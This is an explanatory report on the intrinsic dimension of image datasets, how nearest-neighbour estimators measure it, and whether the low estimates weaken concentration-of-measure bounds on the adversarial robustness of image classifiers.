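# The low intrinsic dimension of image datasets and what it does to concentration bounds on adversarial robustness

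## What are intrinsic dimension and concentration of measure, and why do they meet?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "7" or "beagle", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and in 2013 researchers first demonstrated that these networks can return a wrong label after a change to the pixels so slight that a person may not notice it. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. New attacks quickly defeated most of the early defences, and around 2018 several groups began to ask whether any defence could succeed. Some proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples.

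Proofs of these bounds on adversarial robustness use concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. An image with many pixels is a point in such a space. But photographs and handwritten digits fill very little of the space and appear to vary in only a few dozen independent directions, so the bounds may not apply to them. The number of these directions is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

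### Images as points

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A list of n numbers gives the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space called pixel space, and n is the ambient dimension. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so n is 784. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and at 224 by 224 pixels n is 150,528.

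*The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that images that look like noise fill almost all of pixel space. Recognizable pictures occupy a thin remainder, and a simple experiment gives an idea of its shape. Lawrence (2006), in *The Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, took one handwritten 6, measuring 64 by 57 pixels, and rotated it through a full circle in one-degree steps. This produced 360 images, each a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. When Lawrence projected the points onto two of the main directions in which they varied, they formed a ring. The dataset has an ambient dimension of 3,648, the number of pixels, and an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone determines each image.

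If the 6 could also slide sideways, describing the images would take two numbers, and if its stroke could also thicken, three. Photographs of a fixed scene can likewise be described by numbers for pose, lighting and viewing angle. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) treats the set of all images that such settings produce as a curved surface in pixel space.

Such a surface is called a manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a d-dimensional manifold as an extension of a smooth curve or surface to any number of dimensions, where d coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. The Earth's surface, for example, curves through three dimensions, but latitude and longitude locate any town on it, so d is 2 and n is 3. The data manifold is the d-dimensional surface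 on or near which the images of a dataset are supposed to lie.

The manifold has to be curved. The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is a double exposure, not a natural image, so the straight line between them leaves the manifold. Counting the flat directions needed to contain the manifold therefore tends to overstate d. Lawrence's ring, for example, needs at least two flat directions, though a single angle generates it.

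Images may lie near a low-dimensional surface rather than exactly on it. *Kernel Scaling for Manifold Learning and Classification* (2017) rotates an MNIST 6 to 320 angles, which gives a ring of images, and then adds random noise to each pixel, which pushes every image slightly off the ring in all 784 directions. Real images carry noise of this kind, and nobody knows in advance how many settings generated them or whether they lie on a smooth surface at all. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial but finds good support for it in image data, and estimates the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet at between 26 and 43.

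### Small changes and adversarial risk

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps of brightness, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The same shift on an ImageNet picture has the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of 12.2, because the picture has more pixels. An ℓ2 distance therefore means little unless it is compared with the typical norm, the average length of a data vector, which also grows with the number of pixels.

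*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines an ε-adversarial example for an image x from class c as a point within distance ε of x that receives a label other than c. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead requires that the classifier's label for the altered point differ from that point's correct label. A perfect classifier can have adversarial examples under the first definition but not the second. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) adds a third definition, which compares the classifier's label for the altered point with its label for the original. According to that paper, the three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

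Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn image has an adversarial example within distance ε. Under Mahloujifar and colleagues' definition, it equals the error rate when ε = 0.

### Concentration and the half-sphere

Take any set A of points and add every point that lies within ε of it. The enlarged set, $A_\epsilon$, is the ε-expansion of A. Now let μ be the probability distribution of the data, so that μ(A) is the chance that a random image falls in A. The concentration function, in the form that Mahloujifar and colleagues use, is

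$$h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon)=\inf\{\mu(A_\epsilon) : \mu(A)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The concentration function gives the smallest probability that a set of probability at least α can have after it is expanded by a given distance. If this value is close to 1 for a moderate α, almost all the data lies near every set of at least that probability, and the distribution is concentrated. Mathematicians usually fix α at one half and record the probability left uncovered, so in their convention a small value means strong concentration.

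A sphere shows the effect most simply. Spread probability evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and let A be the southern half. On an ordinary globe, the points within 0.1 of the southern half (on the Earth, a strip about 640 kilometres wide north of the equator) bring the total from 50% to 55% of the surface. In n dimensions, according to a bound that Shafahi and colleagues take from the mathematical literature, the expansion covers at least

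$$1-\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

of the surface. For n = 784 and ε = 0.1 that is 98.7%. By symmetry the northern half grows just as much, so a band reaching 0.1 either side of the equator holds more than 97% of the area. On the globe the same band holds 10%.

A random point on a high-dimensional unit sphere usually lies close to the equator because its height above the equator is only one of its n coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical height is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.036 for n = 784 and 0.0026 for n = 150,528. The choice of pole is arbitrary, so a random point lies close to the equator for almost any pole. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, lists concentration among the phenomena that do not arise in dimension 3 or 7.

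The half-sphere expands least of all sets that cover half the sphere. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the least amount by which a set of a given size must expand. The formula therefore holds for any set with at least half the area, however irregular its outline, and the regions into which a neural network divides its inputs can be very irregular.

Much smaller sets need two expansions to cover nearly the whole sphere. Let A cover 1% of the sphere, and let b be a distance at which every set covering half the sphere expands to more than 99%. Then $A_b$ must cover more than half. Otherwise, the points farther than b from A would make up at least half the sphere, and expanding that set by b would cover more than 99%. The expanded set would then overlap A, which is impossible because every point in the original set is farther than b from A. Expanding $A_b$ by b again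 therefore covers more than 99%. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a result of this form for concentrated spaces in general. The figures below follow from these two arguments for a sphere of radius 1, where the distance from pole to pole along the surface is 3.14. The dataset names indicate only the value of n, since real images do not spread evenly over a sphere.

| Ambient dimension n | Share of the sphere within 0.1 of a half-sphere | Distance that expands any set of 1% to 99% |
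|---|---|---|
| 3 (a globe) | 55% | 2.74 |
| 784 (as in MNIST) | at least 98.7% | at most 0.206 |
| 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10) | all but one part in 7 million | at most 0.104 |
| 150,528 (as in ImageNet) | all but one part in 10³²⁷ | at most 0.015 |

*High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Andrews, 2010) gives the bound with n − 2 in the exponent, where Shafahi and colleagues have n − 1. At these values of n, the difference doesn't change any figure in the table.

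### From growing sets to adversarial examples

The argument for unavoidable adversarial examples now takes three steps. Start from the classifier's error region, the set of all inputs that it labels wrongly. No real classifier is perfect, so this region has some probability, say 1%. Next, expand the region by ε. If the distribution of images is concentrated, the expansion covers almost everything. Almost every image therefore lies within ε of a point that the classifier gets wrong, and that point is an adversarial example. Mahloujifar and colleagues state the result as an inequality for any classifier f:

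$$\text{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(f)\ \ge\ h(\mu,\text{Risk}(f),\epsilon),$$

where Risk(f) is the ordinary error rate. The proof is short, because in their sense of the term an image has an adversarial example exactly when it lies in the ε-expansion of the error region. The inequality makes no reference to neural networks or to training. A better classifier can have a smaller error region, but it cannot keep that region from growing.

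Shafahi and colleagues apply the same steps to a different starting set, and their version holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the data. They choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space, which always exists when there are two or more classes. The inputs with any other label then make up at least half of the space, and expanding that set by ε leaves only a small part of the space uncovered. An image of class c can be both correctly labelled and more than ε away from every other label only in that uncovered part.

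A small region can still have high probability if the images of class c are concentrated in it. The bound therefore multiplies the region's area by the peak density of the class, relative to uniform density. On the sphere with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, if the density of a class never exceeds ten times the uniform density, the chance that an image from that class is safe is less than one in 700,000. If the density peaks at a hundred million times the uniform density, the product exceeds one and the bound guarantees nothing.

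### Two opposite uses of "concentrated"

The literature uses "concentrated" in two conflicting senses. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call a distribution concentrated when nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. They prove that a classifier robust to small perturbations can exist only if the data of at least one class are packed in this way. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, uses the word in the sense of the concentration function, so that highly concentrated data force a high adversarial risk. The packed sense appears on both sides of the debate. Shafahi and colleagues, whose theorems rest on concentration of measure, exempt distributions that are "excessively concentrated", by which they mean densely packed. Pope and colleagues also describe images as highly concentrated in the packed sense.

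Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the clash by using "localized" for probability packed into a tiny volume. This report does the same, and from here on "concentrated" refers only to the concentration function.

If half of a dataset lies in one tiny ball and half in another ball far away, the data are localized but not concentrated, because the first ball has probability one half and expanding it modestly adds no probability. If each ball is a class, no small perturbation can move a point across a boundary midway between them. Data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are concentrated but not localized. Data in a single tiny ball are localized, and they are also concentrated once ε exceeds the width of the ball. Localization alone is therefore not enough for a robust classifier to exist, and Pal and colleagues need a further condition that keeps the classes apart.

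### The question that low dimension raises

A surface of lower dimension than the space around it has no volume in that space, just as a line drawn on paper has no area. If images lay exactly on a data manifold whose intrinsic dimension d was smaller than the dimension n of pixel space, they would be extremely localized, and a bound that assumes limited density in pixel space would not apply.

The other consequence is that adding pixels need not make the exponent in the sphere bound grow. The n − 1 in that exponent is the dimension of the sphere's surface, so for a d-dimensional sphere inside pixel space it becomes d, regardless of the number of pixels. With Pope and colleagues' estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, the exponent at a given ε would be about 3,500 to 5,800 times smaller.

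Real images do not lie on a round sphere, so the intrinsic dimension of an image dataset cannot simply replace the number of pixels in a bound proved for the sphere. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the concentration theorems apply to actual image distributions. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still left open how far high-dimensional geometry explains the vulnerability of real classifiers. The theorems give strong bounds because the number of dimensions is high, and it is not settled how strong the bounds remain when the images have only a few dozen degrees of freedom.

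## How is the dimension of an image dataset estimated from distances between images?

The figure of a few dozen degrees of freedom comes from counting how many images in the dataset lie within a distance r of a given image in pixel space. If the images lay along a line, doubling r would double the count. On a flat sheet the count would quadruple, and in a solid block it would grow by a factor of eight. In general the count grows as $r^d$, where d is the dimension, so d can be estimated from the growth rate without finding the data manifold or choosing coordinates on it.

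When d is large, a small increase in radius brings in many more points, so an image's nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance. Suppose the nearest neighbour is at distance 8. The fifth nearest would be at about 17.9 on a two-dimensional surface, at 9.1 if d = 12, and at 8.004 if the points filled the 3,072-dimensional pixel space of CIFAR-10. Estimating the dimension of an image dataset therefore means measuring small relative differences between neighbour distances.

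These distances are measured in straight lines through pixel space, but the data manifold is curved. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025) note in *Manifold Dimension Estimation* that two points that look close in pixel space may be far apart along the manifold. A smooth manifold is almost flat over short distances, so many estimators use only the nearest few neighbours.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

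Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turn the counting idea into a formula. They treat the images around a given image x as a Poisson process, the standard model of independently scattered random points, and assume that their density is constant within a small ball around x. If the dataset has N images, the expected number within distance t of x is then $c\,t^d$, where c is the product of N, the density at x and the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1.

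Now suppose that M images lie within a radius R of x, at distances $T_1,\dots,T_M$. The logarithm of the likelihood of these distances is

$$\ln L=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln\left(c\,d\,T_j^{\,d-1}\right)-c\,R^d.$$

The sum is large when the model expects many points at the distances where neighbours actually lie, and the last term subtracts the number of points that the model expects in the whole ball. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the pair of values c and d for which the observed distances are most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives $cR^d=M$, so the expected count in the ball has to equal the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero, and using this equality, gives

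$$\hat d=\frac{M}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln(R/T_j)}.$$

The density, which nobody knows, has dropped out. In practice Levina and Bickel fix the number of neighbours k and let R be the distance to the k-th one. The estimate at x is then

$$\hat d_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Only ratios of distances enter the formula, so multiplying every pixel value by a constant doesn't change the result. If a point is chosen uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball, the logarithm of the ratio of the ball's radius to the point's distance from the centre is 1/d on average. The bracket averages k − 1 of these logarithms, so it estimates 1/d.

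Suppose an image's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 8.0, 8.6, 9.0, 9.3 and 9.5. Dividing 9.5 by each of the other four distances and taking natural logarithms gives 0.172, 0.100, 0.054 and 0.021. Their mean is 0.0867, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of that mean, about 11.5. If the nearest neighbour had been at 7.5 instead of 8.0, the estimate would have been 9.7. Levina and Bickel's approximate variance, $d^2/(k-3)$, implies that an estimate from a single image with k = 5 has a standard deviation of about 70% of d, so the method needs an average over many images.

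### Why the average runs over inverses

Levina and Bickel averaged the separate estimates of all the images. In a comment on their paper in 2005, MacKay and Ghahramani recommended averaging the brackets, which estimate 1/d, and inverting only at the end:

$$\frac{1}{\hat d_k}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_1)}+\dots+\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_N)}\right).$$

The two procedures can give quite different results. If two images have brackets of 0.05 and 0.15, their separate estimates are 20 and 6.7, with a mean of 13.3, while the mean bracket of 0.10 gives 10. Chance makes some brackets too small and others too large. Averaging the brackets cancels these errors, but averaging the estimates doesn't, because a bracket that is too small raises the estimate by more than a bracket that is too large by the same amount lowers it. Levina and Bickel's calculation implies that the estimate from a single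 image averages (k − 1)/(k − 2) times the true dimension d. That is twice the true value at k = 3, a third too high at k = 5 and 6% too high at k = 20.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) derives the same rule from the likelihood. If every image shares one d, MacKay and Ghahramani's average gives the value that maximizes the joint likelihood of all the distances. Levina and Bickel mention a different correction for the same bias, dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1. Applying both corrections makes the estimate too low by a factor of (k − 2)/(k − 1).

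Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 2.1 from 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Their estimate was 4.3 for 698 images of an artificial face that varied in lighting, vertical angle and horizontal angle, and 3.1 for 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a single curve. They consider both image estimates reasonable because two-dimensional pictures of a three-dimensional object need several basic views to represent its poses. But this argument counts linear directions, and a curved manifold can need more of those than its dimension, as Lawrence's ring does. By the definition of d used here, a hand turning along one curve should give a dimension of 1, so the excess must come from other changes in the video or from error in the estimate.

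### Two neighbours, or all pairs

The assumption of constant density is easier to believe in a smaller ball. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, therefore use only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Given the second distance, the nearest neighbour lies at random inside a ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds some value μ is the chance that the nearest neighbour falls within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre, which is $\mu^{-d}$. The ratio therefore has the cumulative distribution

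$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d},$$

which statisticians know as a Pareto distribution. Half of all ratios should lie below $2^{1/d}$, or 1.41 for d = 2, 1.06 for d = 12 and 1.02 for d = 40.

To find d, Facco and colleagues compute the ratio μ for every image, sort the ratios, and take the proportion of the data up to each one as an estimate of F. If they plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, the points should lie near a straight line through the origin with slope d. A few images with very large ratios can tilt the line, so the method discards the largest 10% of ratios. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 without trimming and 22.16 with it. Trimming only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube, and left it at 2.01 for a Swiss roll.

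*intRinsic* (2021) describes an R package with maximum-likelihood and Bayesian versions of the same estimator, as well as the straight-line fit. The maximum-likelihood version divides the number of images by the sum of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$. This is Levina and Bickel's formula with k = 2, averaged MacKay and Ghahramani's way, so the two methods differ mainly in how large a neighbourhood they use.

The correlation dimension is an older method, which *Lizard Brain*, a review of methods for complex datasets, classes as fractal. It uses all pairs of images. Let C(r) be the fraction of pairs closer together than r. If C(r) grows as $r^d$, a plot of ln C(r) against ln r has slope d, which is the estimated dimension. The user has to decide which stretch of the plot to treat as straight, and this choice can determine the estimate. For the rotating hand, Levina and Bickel found two straight stretches, with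 slopes of 19.7 and 3.9. In their simulations on spheres, the correlation dimension had the smallest bias of three methods, but its standard deviation was at least ten times that of the maximum-likelihood estimator.

### Estimates for seven image datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, averaging over inverses, to seven datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), CelebA (faces of celebrities) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes). The estimates depend on the number of neighbours k.

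| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Pope and colleagues write that the ranking of the datasets doesn't depend on k, which is nearly true. CelebA moves from below CIFAR-100 to above it between k = 5 and k = 10, but the other six datasets keep their order.

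Finding the nearest neighbours of every image in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, because a million images form about 500 billion pairs. Pope and colleagues therefore compute the estimate only at a random fraction of the images, called anchors, but search the entire dataset for each anchor's neighbours. With one anchor per thousand images, a million images require about a billion distances. Because the anchors are chosen at random, the expected value of the result stays the same. Thinning out the dataset itself would leave the remaining neighbours farther apart, so the density would have to be constant over a larger ball.

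The estimates are lower for subsets of a dataset. For their learning experiments, Pope and colleagues drew five random pairs of classes from each of four datasets and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. At the smallest k, the average estimates were 7.5 for MNIST, 8.5 for SVHN, 11.4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.4 for ImageNet. At the largest k, the estimates for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rose to 13.2, 18.3 and 21.6. Two classes of ImageNet at this resolution appear to have about half the dimension of the full dataset. The subsets have fewer kinds of object, less detail and far fewer images, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference lowers the estimate.

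### A check on pictures of limited dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a photograph collection, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial images whose dimension they could at least put an upper bound on. They used BigGAN, a neural network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of 128 random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. They set all but 10 of the latent entries to zero, drew the other 10 at random, and generated many pictures of a basenji, a breed of dog. As the number of pictures grew, the estimates settled around 10, though they varied with k.

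Pictures generated with 10 free entries have dimension at most 10. BigGAN is a chain of linear maps, shifts and rectifiers (functions that replace negative numbers by zero), and none of these operations can raise the dimension of a set. They can lower it, for example if a rectifier returns zero over a whole range of inputs or if an entry has no effect on pictures of dogs. An estimate of 7 for pictures with 10 free entries may therefore be correct, but an estimate of 12 must be too high. The estimates for pictures of coffee stayed below 10 at every k, and Pope and colleagues suggest that the dimension of these pictures is in fact less than 10.

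They then varied the number of free entries, using 10,000 basenji pictures each time. The last column of the table below is this report's own calculation, which multiplies each published estimate by (k − 1)/(k − 2).

| Free latent entries | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | Range after multiplying by (k − 1)/(k − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 to 5.8 |
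| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.2 to 12.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 20 to 21 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 29 to 32 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 | 34 to 40 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 33 to 40 |

The published estimates rise steeply between k = 3 and k = 10, although the Poisson model predicts the same value at every k. Pope and colleagues attribute the rise to a positive bias that increases with k, citing Levina and Bickel. But in Levina and Bickel's simulations on Gaussian data, the estimate fell below the true value at large k. Multiplying the published estimates by (k − 1)/(k − 2) removes almost all of the rise, and for 16 or more free entries it leaves a slight fall, as in those simulations. This would be expected if the code divided by k − 2 and also averaged the inverses, which would correct the same bias twice. The double correction is an inference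 from the figures, since Pope and colleagues do not report one and the formula in their paper has k − 1.

The same multiplication largely removes the variation with k in the estimates for real images. It gives about 14 for MNIST at all four values of k, 26 to 28 for CIFAR-10, and 45 to 52 for ImageNet, though CelebA still ranges from 18 to 27. If the inference is right, the lowest published estimate for ImageNet, 26, is an artefact of using three neighbours, and the 43 at k = 20, where the factor is only 1.06, is closer to the method's true result. The check on generated pictures would also be less reassuring, because the estimate for eight free entries would be about 12 at every k, 50% above the limit of eight. Either way, the estimate for ImageNet is far below the pixel count.

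The bottom two rows of the table are almost identical. The pictures may vary in no more than about 35 directions, since BigGAN only has to draw one breed of dog, or 10,000 pictures may be too few to reveal more. An upper limit on the dimension isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Estimates since 2021

Several later groups have applied nearest-neighbour estimators to images, mostly using features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, rather than pixels. *Twins* (2026) reports a two-neighbour estimate of about 15 for the features of SigLIP, a network that represents each image by 768 numbers. Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, ran the maximum-likelihood estimator with k = 20 on features of satellite images from 13 networks and got values between 6.3 and 20.7. These values had little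 to do with the number of features. Two networks of the same family, one with 512 features and the other with 2,048, both gave about 16.

The dimension of a network's features is an uncertain guide to the dimension of the images. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained networks on sets of 1,750 images from two classes and applied the estimator, again with k = 20, to each layer. The estimated dimension rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. The peak averaged 39 for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, 26 for SVHN and 14 for MNIST, roughly double the estimates for the raw images. Halving the ImageNet figure gives about 20, in line with Pope and colleagues' values for pairs of classes.

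Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the networks don't compress the images to the smallest possible number of variables, and don't need to. That doesn't explain how the peak can exceed the dimension of the images. Their networks consist of the same kinds of operation as BigGAN, and these operations cannot raise the dimension of a set. So either the estimate for the pixels is too low or the estimate for the features is too high. The estimate for the pixels could be too low if the images vary only slightly in some directions. With 1,750 images, neighbours lie far apart, and variation much smaller than the gaps between them has almost no effect on the distances. A network can amplify this weak variation enough to affect the distances between features.

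The estimate therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood as well as on the images. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, warn that a dimension given without its scale can mislead, and propose a way to choose the scale separately at each point. Their estimator draws two balls around every point, the inner one with a fraction τ of the outer one's radius, and compares the total numbers of neighbours inside them. The inner ball should hold a share $\tau^d$ of the points in the outer one, so

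$$\hat d=\frac{\ln(\text{inner count}/\text{outer count})}{\ln\tau}.$$

If the inner radius is 0.9 of the outer one and 300 of every 1,000 neighbours within the outer radius also lie within the inner one, d is 11.4. Di Noia and colleagues set the outer radius by enlarging the neighbourhood one point at a time until a statistical test shows that the density at its edge differs from the density at its centre. The test uses d to compute volumes, so the procedure starts from the two-neighbour estimate, then alternates between setting the radius and re-estimating d until d stops changing.

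### How many images a classifier needs

Pope and colleagues measured d because, according to learning theory results they cite, the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between two classes grows exponentially with d and doesn't depend on n. They tested this with BigGAN pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. They made four datasets with 16, 32, 64 and 128 free latent entries, all with images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. They trained a standard network (ResNet-18) on increasingly large training sets from each dataset, continuing until it fitted each set completely, then measured its error on 1,700 new pictures. The network needed more training pictures to reach a given error when the pictures had more free latent entries.

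For the second test they kept 128 free entries and varied the image size from 16 by 16 pixels to 256 by 256, which raised n by a factor of 256, from 768 to 196,608. The number of examples the network needed hardly changed. Pope and colleagues call this the first experimental demonstration that intrinsic dimension matters for generalization in deep networks and ambient dimension doesn't. But it is a weak test of whether ambient dimension matters, because they resized the images by copying or dropping pixels. Copying a pixel four times raises n without adding useful information or noise. The experiment also measured accuracy on new images, not adversarial robustness.

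Pope and colleagues ran a similar test without a generator on FONTS, a collection of printed characters. They started with plain characters and added up to four kinds of change (scaling, shifting, rotation and shearing). At k = 5, the estimated dimension rose from 3.2 with no changes to 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and finally 9.4 with all four. The number of examples the network needed rose in broadly the same order, as it did when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images.

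Real photographs follow this pattern less closely. In the experiment with pairs of classes, datasets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more training examples, but some of the curves crossed when the training sets were small, and the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was narrower than expected from their estimates. The full datasets also differ in ways other than dimension. CIFAR-10 has a slightly higher estimated dimension than CIFAR-100 at every k, yet the best accuracy Pope and colleagues list is 99.37% for CIFAR-10 and 93.51% for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

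## How far can the low estimates be trusted?

A nearest-neighbour estimate assumes that an image's neighbours lie close to it, where the data manifold is nearly flat and the density nearly constant. A rough calculation shows how close they are. Suppose that N images fill a d-dimensional ball of radius R evenly, and take an image at the centre. On average, $N(r/R)^d$ images lie within distance r of it. This number reaches 1 at

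$$r=R\,N^{-1/d},$$

so the nearest neighbour is roughly that far away. The table below applies the formula to Pope and colleagues' estimates at k = 20.

| Dataset | Training images N | Estimated d | Distance to the nearest neighbour, as a share of R | Images needed to bring that share down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 13 | 0.43 | 10¹³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 26 | 0.66 | 10²⁶ |
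| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 43 | 0.72 | 10⁴³ |

In a model where images evenly fill a round ball, the nearest neighbour of an ImageNet photograph is almost three quarters of the way to the edge of the data, so the neighbourhoods are not local. Real images don't fill a ball evenly, and the calculation assumes the estimated dimensions are correct. But if the true dimensions are higher, the neighbours are even farther away. For MNIST at d = 97, the nearest neighbour would be 0.89 of the way to the edge.

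Neighbourhoods this large make the estimate too low. In a flat disc, 19% of the area lies in the outer tenth of the radius. In a 26-dimensional ball, 94% of the volume does, so nearly every image is close to the edge of the data, and a ball wide enough to reach its neighbours extends into empty space. As the ball's radius $r$ grows, a larger share of the ball falls outside the data, so the number of images inside grows more slowly than $r^d$. The estimate of $d$ is this growth rate, so it comes out too low. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) treats two-neighbour estimates as lower bounds because they fall short unless the number of samples grows exponentially with $d$.

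### Tests on data of known dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured this bias on artificial data in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from a ball of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and applied the two-neighbour and maximum-likelihood estimators. Both gave estimates that were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove it. With the true dimension fixed at 50, varying the ambient dimension hardly affected the estimates. A high pixel count therefore doesn't distort the estimate by itself, at least when the extra coordinates carry no noise.

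Real images carry noise, and Pope and colleagues tested its effect by adding noise of known dimension to CIFAR-10. They placed a cube with sides of length 1 and a chosen number of dimensions at a random angle in pixel space, then added a random point from the cube to each image. The noisy dataset must have at least as many dimensions as the cube.

| Dimensions of added noise | Estimate at k = 3 | Estimate at k = 5 | Estimate at k = 5 as a share of the added dimensions |
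|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 19.7 | 27.6 | 11% |
| 512 | 30.9 | 42.5 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 57.1 | 78.3 | 8% |
| 1,536 | 77.8 | 110.2 | 7% |
| 2,048 | 110.0 | 153.4 | 7% |
| 2,560 | 136.1 | 196.6 | 8% |

The estimate for CIFAR-10 without noise is 21 at k = 5, so adding 256 dimensions of noise raised it by less than 7. Pope and colleagues attribute the small increase to the small number of images, and add that the original differences between images may still dominate the distances.

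The noise adds about 43 to every squared distance between images, because the squared distance between two independent random points in the 256-dimensional cube is about 256/6 and varies little from pair to pair. For the image in the previous section whose five nearest neighbours lay at distances from 8.0 to 9.5, the estimate was 11.5. With the noise, these distances become 10.3 to 11.5, their ratios move closer to 1, and the estimate rises to 17.7, but a dataset with more than 250 dimensions can still give an estimate below 30.

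If the bias lowered every estimate by the same proportion, comparisons between datasets would still be valid. Schulte and Rügamer argue that it doesn't, using estimates from the layers of neural networks. Like the operations in BigGAN, a layer cannot raise the dimension of the data, because it stretches distances by at most some factor L. The ball of radius Lr around an output therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around the input, so probability cannot shrink faster with the radius after the layer than before it. Yet in most studies the estimates rise through the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they estimated each ImageNet class separately. The bias must therefore lower the estimates by different proportions at different layers. The proportion could also differ between datasets, so even the ranking of image datasets by dimension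 is uncertain.

Different nearest-neighbour methods also give different estimates for the same images. Pope and colleagues compared their estimator with the two-neighbour method, GeoMLE and a graph method. GeoMLE extends the maximum-likelihood method to allow for curvature and uneven density, and the graph method measures distances along chains of neighbouring images.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
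|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, k = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| Two neighbours | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distances | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

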